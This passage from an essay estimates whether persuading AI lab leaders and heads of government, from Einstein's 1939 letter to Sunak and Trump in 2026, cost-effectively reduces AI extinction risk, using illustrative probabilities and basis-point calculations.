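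The July attack may have influenced everyone. Kanchwala reports in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between laboratories more viable. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Other researchers had left laboratories over safety before, but the companies had not responded this way. Coxon's post probably helped Amodei get an audience more than it changed his mind.

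| Leader | What he endorsed | What he promised at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower gains in capability, common limits among companies in democracies, then agreement with other countries | Outside evaluators with the access of employees |
| Altman | Pacing the frontier | The same evaluators, and no sale of shares to the public until 2027 |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | No specific policy |

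None of these promises included slowing down. An evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast, which might shame it into stopping, but the evaluator can't force it to stop. Delaying a share sale costs a company money and may reduce the pressure to grow, but the company can still train models at full speed in the meantime.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would help against criminals who misuse AI, but it would do much less to prevent a company from losing control of a system it keeps to itself. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported Amodei's proposal. This is consistent with Hassabis's reasons for rejecting a moratorium, since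 Amodei was proposing coordination among a few companies rather than a halt.

All of these leaders had commercial interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A limit on everyone's progress could protect whoever is ahead. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "evil" but reversed his view of the company by July, and his own company supplied it with computing power. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He added that they faced huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Slowing down would lower the risk just as much if the motive were self-interested,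 but that motive might disappear if a company lost its lead or the legal danger passed.

The case that the statements raised the risk is weaker. They might have reassured people that the companies had the problem under control, which would have reduced support for laws. Trump rejected a slowdown within days, but he had shown little support for one before.

In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. It also defends the company's strategy, a "race to the top" in which competitors copy good practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

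In December, the blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that the best practices it promotes are still woefully inadequate. He noted that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. This is a serious objection because it removes one reason for staying in front. Amodei must then justify leading with the other reason, that Anthropic's superintelligence would be enough safer than a rival's to make up for the extra speed.

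Finding out whether any of these leaders changed course requires knowing what each company would otherwise have done. The evaluators might be able to help if they can see a training schedule from before the announcement, because they could then check whether the company later postponed anything on it.

### The problem with famous cases

Musk's case shows that a person can accept the argument about extinction, act on it energetically, and do something that may well have raised the risk. A donor who had set *q*, the chance that a target's action helps, at 100% would have to lower it. But his case doesn't show by how much, because Musk is famous for founding organizations and may not be typical of the people she hopes to persuade.

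In a hypothetical group of 100 executives who hear the argument, 80 do nothing, 15 quietly make their companies safer, and 5 start new laboratories that raise the risk. Among the 20 who act, *q* is 75%. If journalists write about all five founders but only one of the other 15, a reader sees six cases, five of them harmful, and puts *q* at 17%. If the benefit and harm are equal, the reader would give up on an approach whose actual *q* is well above the break-even probability. The bias can also run the other way, because histories may never mention an executive who hears how powerful AI will become and privately doubles his research budget.

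The famous cases are also not independent of each other. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he feared Hassabis, some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Suppose the donor thinks *q* is 70% and is as confident as if she had already seen ten cases, seven of them good. If she counts these four laboratories as four new harmful cases, her estimate falls to 7 in 14, or 50%. If she counts them as one tangled case, it falls only to 7 in 11, or 64%. (She might also decide that some of them were not harmful at all.)

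It would be better to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. A researcher could draw names at random from the roughly 350 people who signed the May 2023 statement and trace what each person did afterwards. If fifty of them had done something that affected AI, the estimated share whose actions helped would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The hard part would be agreeing on which actions had helped.

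## Heads of government who were approached

The best-known attempt to warn a head of government about a dangerous technology is the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The idea came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Szilard had no way of reaching the president and thought Einstein's name would help. In July he visited Einstein, who was on holiday on Long Island, and explained how a nuclear chain reaction might work. Einstein hadn't thought of it but understood at once.

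Szilard asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to deliver the letter, but Lindbergh didn't answer and was soon speaking on the radio against American involvement in the war. Szilard settled on Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt. Einstein signed the letter at the start of August, but war broke out in Europe and Sachs didn't meet Roosevelt until 11 October. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt saw that the point was to stop the Nazis from blowing America up, and told an aide that this required action. Ten days later a new government committee on uranium, which had an initial budget of $6,000 for experiments, held its first meeting.

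The committee was slow. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had gone with Szilard to see Einstein, compared the experience to swimming in syrup. The push for a full-scale project came largely from a British report in 1941 that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research, took its findings to the president that October, and the Manhattan Project began in 1942. Historians such as Alex Wellerstein therefore think the letter mattered much less than its fame suggests. One could even argue that the letter caused delay, because once an official committee existed, nobody else had to take charge. But the first test was in July 1945, so even a three-month shift either way could have decided whether the United States had a bomb to use in that war.

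Einstein came to regret signing. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though the danger of a German bomb was some justification. He couldn't have known in 1939 that the Germans would fail, so his regret doesn't show that signing was a bad decision at the time. His case shows that an approach can reach a leader and prompt action, yet make a doubtful difference to the outcome and leave the person who made it unsure whether it did more good than harm.

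Szilard also tried to persuade a president to hold back on the atomic bomb. In March 1945 Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, this time to get Szilard a meeting, but Roosevelt died before it took place. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, the next secretary of state, who was not persuaded. In July about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but Truman apparently never saw it. Szilard had far more expert support than in 1939, but he was now asking a government to give up an advantage it had paid for.

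In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe it as a deliberate echo of Einstein's letter. The appeal asked the US government for international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together, according to the L.A. Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. It is more like the 1945 petition than Einstein's letter, because many people jointly asked for restraint and no intermediary like Sachs took their request to the president.

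### Rishi Sunak

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, was much easier to interest. On 24 May 2023 he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei together in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced a summit on AI safety.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend.

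The meeting in May can't have caused the taskforce, because the government had announced the £100 million in April. Sunak also had other reasons to act, since he liked technology, wanted Britain to lead in something after Brexit, and was watching the White House and the EU prepare their own measures. But less visible people may have influenced him. Two investors had roles in his plans. Matt Clifford helped organise the summit, and Ian Hogarth led the taskforce after publishing an essay that called for a slower race to "God-like AI". *Politico* reported in September 2023 that people linked to effective altruism had gained influence over Sunak's plans. Britain would probably have had some kind of AI testing body without any of them. It seems less likely that another prime minister would have brought China to a summit on catastrophic AI risk that year, given that members of Sunak's own party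 objected to the invitation.

After his government ended, Labour kept the institute running and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute founded alongside it also survives under another name, and The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* says it tests AI models. But later summits in Paris and New Delhi gave safety much less prominence, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris declaration.

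A rough calculation suggests that even a small share of the credit would have been valuable. If the £100 million (about $125 million) reduced risk at a cost of $27 million per basis point, Nuño Sempere's median estimate for the safety community, it removed 4.6 basis points. If there was also an even chance that Britain would have spent the money anyway, and private persuasion deserves a tenth of the credit for the remaining half, persuasion removed 0.23 basis points. The same reduction would have cost about $6 million through safety research. Apart from the budget and Sempere's estimate, the figures are illustrative.

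Sunak's is a favourable case for persuasion, though, because he did nothing that required a British company to slow down and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. A donor who took him as typical would overestimate her chances of persuading a president who has far more to lose. Critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention from harms AI was already causing, and that the companies had too much influence over the people who were supposed to oversee them.

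### Donald Trump up to the summer of 2026

In June 2024, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Brad Lightcap showed Donald Trump, then a candidate, a tool that generates images and video. Trump and Brockman used it to depict a golf course on the moon. People familiar with the meeting told The Straits Times that Trump then asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him. The executives said watermarks and similar techniques could limit the danger. Trump had identified a real risk on his own within minutes, but it was a personal one, and their answer gave him little reason to worry about anything larger.

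The subject became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its new Mythos model was good at finding unknown weaknesses in software. Trump's advisers were divided. According to The Straits Times, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted stronger protections, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks thought rules would hold the industry back. Vice President JD Vance had suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies disclose information.

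Early drafts of an executive order would have required companies to share their models with the government before release. Sacks called Trump about a draft he thought too restrictive, and Trump dropped it. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," Trump told reporters in mid-May. The version he signed on 2 June asks companies to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. According to Sanger and Volz, it exempts open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

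Sacks's call doesn't seem to have been unusual. Michael Garcia, a former official at the government's cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy then changes or is dropped. So callers Trump knows can quickly persuade him not to act on AI, but nobody appears to have had comparable success persuading him to act.

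The June order also shows that a policy's wording can be a poor guide to how companies will respond. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. It lifted them in early July, but Anthropic and OpenAI both kept treating the voluntary reviews as compulsory. If an envoy had won stronger wording, it might have changed the companies' behaviour less than the threat of restrictions did.

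### From "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He told another reporter that there would always be something to stop the machines: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump's worry was losing to China, which he said was about a year behind.

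On 13 September Trump warned against slowing down AI but did not oppose some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). A day later he wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that his government already had tremendous power over the companies. The Los Angeles Times notes that China's spy chief warned the same day that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

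Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 24 September. That morning Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit to keep AI under human control. Despite Trump's remark, the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes Bessent as hoping the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release.

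Five days later Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls to track what their AI can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the staff running the controls, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This is a problem for anyone preparing for a meeting with the government, because in its vocabulary a request to ban superintelligence now sounds like a request to ban AI.

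In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has no background in the technology industry. Its members include Bessent and Vance (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*), so the report is due in about February 2027. One of its first acts was to tell AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", and AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Sacks was still advising the president.

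The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In a television interview broadcast five days later, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as the United States didn't fall behind. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that when the interviewer mentioned a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it.

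Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen later that month. On 20 November he announced that they would create "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January.

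Trump's policy changed a fair amount in ten weeks, but his stated view of extinction hardly changed. In the chain of probabilities, persuasion comes before action, but here some action came without it. He had other reasons to act. His party had just lost an election in which voters of both parties showed their dislike of data centres, a series of technical failures had embarrassed the government, and he needed a result from his trip. Xi may also have persuaded him, or given him an agreement he wanted for its own sake. There is no public evidence that a private campaigner was involved.

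The companies may have reached a similar conclusion about what persuasion can do. In September, a senior industry source told the L.A. Times that the companies were putting less effort into convincing Trump of the dangers than into working with lawmakers on regulation. The source described most of the administration as "accelerationist", or in favour of faster AI development, and said it wasn't clear that the president understood the technology. This is one unnamed person's account, but the approach makes sense because there are several hundred legislators, some of them already worried, and Trump has called the worry a hoax.

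### What a persuaded president might do

If the envoy persuades Trump that AI could cause human extinction, Trump could seek a treaty with China, start a crash programme to build superintelligence first, or put AI companies under state control.

Supporters of a treaty between the United States and China think it is the only way for either country to slow down without handing the lead to the other. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejects a moratorium because he thinks China would overtake the United States. His objection is strong against stopping alone but weaker against a treaty, unless China cheats. Each government regards the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). A bad treaty could raise the risk if only the more careful country obeyed it. Even a good one might never take effect. Guo Shan,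 an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks the election left Trump less able to deliver what he promises.

A crash programme has serious supporters too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that only a government project could keep the most powerful AI secure from China, and that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond, possibly by sabotaging such a project or escalating. The Manhattan Project is also a warning, because it began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany surrendered.

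The effects of state control depend a lot on who is in charge. The government could inspect models and stop dangerous ones, and a bipartisan bill would give it a "kill switch" for emergencies. Sacks warns that almost any guardrail would concentrate power in a few large companies and help China. More worryingly, when Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on the military use of its AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which Vance later wanted to use to make companies disclose information.

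A leader can also learn the wrong lesson about small probabilities. Sanger and Volz recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 2001, which held that the government had to act on even a remote chance that al-Qaeda would get a nuclear weapon. Cheney reasoned this way without an envoy to explain expected value to him. Many critics blame that thinking for the invasion of Iraq, which turned out not to have weapons of mass destruction.

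Suppose that a treaty would remove a net 200 basis points of risk, a crash programme would add 100, and state control would remove 20. If a persuaded Trump chose a treaty 30% of the time, a crash programme 45% and state control 25%, the expected reduction in risk would be 60 − 45 + 5 = 20 basis points. If he chose a treaty only 15% of the time and a crash programme 60%, it would be 30 − 60 + 5 = −25, an increase in risk. The percentages are illustrative, but the second mix is easy to believe because Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

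### Whether his power makes up for the odds

The table gives illustrative ranges for the rest of the chain, assuming a $2 million attempt by a donor with no existing connection to Trump.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a proper conversation | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Persuasion, given access | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Action, given persuasion | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Net effect of the action, in basis points | −25 | 20 | 100 |
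| Counterfactual share | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The chance of reaching this president is lower than for the ordinary head of government in the earlier example because more people want his time. The chance of persuading him is also lower because he has committed himself in public. He can act within days, as the restrictions on Anthropic showed, but one call from Sacks can also stop a draft order, so the range of estimates for the chance that he acts is wide.

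With the middle figures, the attempt has a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing an action and an expected risk reduction of 0.003 basis points, at a cost of $667 million per basis point. With every input at its high value, the expected reduction is 0.7 basis points, at just under $3 million per basis point. The worst case combines high access, persuasion, action and counterfactual share with a net effect of −25, and it adds 0.175 basis points of risk, almost 60 times the reduction in the middle case. The low column is less harmful than this because an envoy who doesn't gain access can't do much damage.

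In this calculation, Trump is ten times less likely than the ordinary leader to be persuaded and to act, so his action would have to reduce risk ten times as much, by 80 basis points instead of 8, for the two approaches to tie. His estimated effect is only 20. To match the illustrative research grant, which costs $53 million per basis point, the net effect would have to be about 253 basis points. Even if a persuaded Trump were certain to seek and obtain a treaty worth 200, approaching him would cost $67 million per basis point, still more than the grant. His power doesn't make up for the low odds unless a treaty would remove much more risk than that.

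The odds depend on who the envoy is, however. If Trump always takes the envoy's calls, the chance of persuading him is 10%, and the other estimates are in the middle of their ranges, the attempt is worth 0.3 basis points, a hundred times as much as the stranger's, and takes only a telephone call. Even if the donor had to spend her whole $2 million finding and convincing such a person, she would pay less than $7 million per basis point. The people known to have this kind of access have mostly used it to argue against restrictions, and those who want restrictions may keep quiet. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but didn't want to cross the president.

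She could also make a smaller request. Trump has already promised guardrails, so an envoy could propose a specific one without arguing about extinction. For example, she might ask that the incident channel with China cover AI systems that escape their developers' control, even if nobody has used them in an attack. Alternatively, she could brief an adviser who is already worried and needs a workable proposal for Clayton's report.

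| Approach, at $2 million each (illustrative) | Access | Persuasion | Action | Net effect if it happens | Counterfactual share | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convince Trump that AI could cause extinction | 2% | 5% | 30% | 20 | 50% | $667 million |
| Propose one term for the joint guardrails | 2% | 20% | 30% | 8 | 50% | $417 million |
| Brief a worried adviser | 20% | 50% | 3% | 8 | 30% | $278 million |

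For the adviser, action means that the proposal becomes policy, and the 3% figure allows for colleagues who might object. Reaching an adviser should also cost much less than reaching a president. At $500,000, it costs $69 million per basis point, close to the figure for the research grant. But an adviser can lose influence with the president, or lose the job, before the proposal is adopted. Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the two officials pushing hardest for stronger protections in September, and Trump had replaced him by late November.
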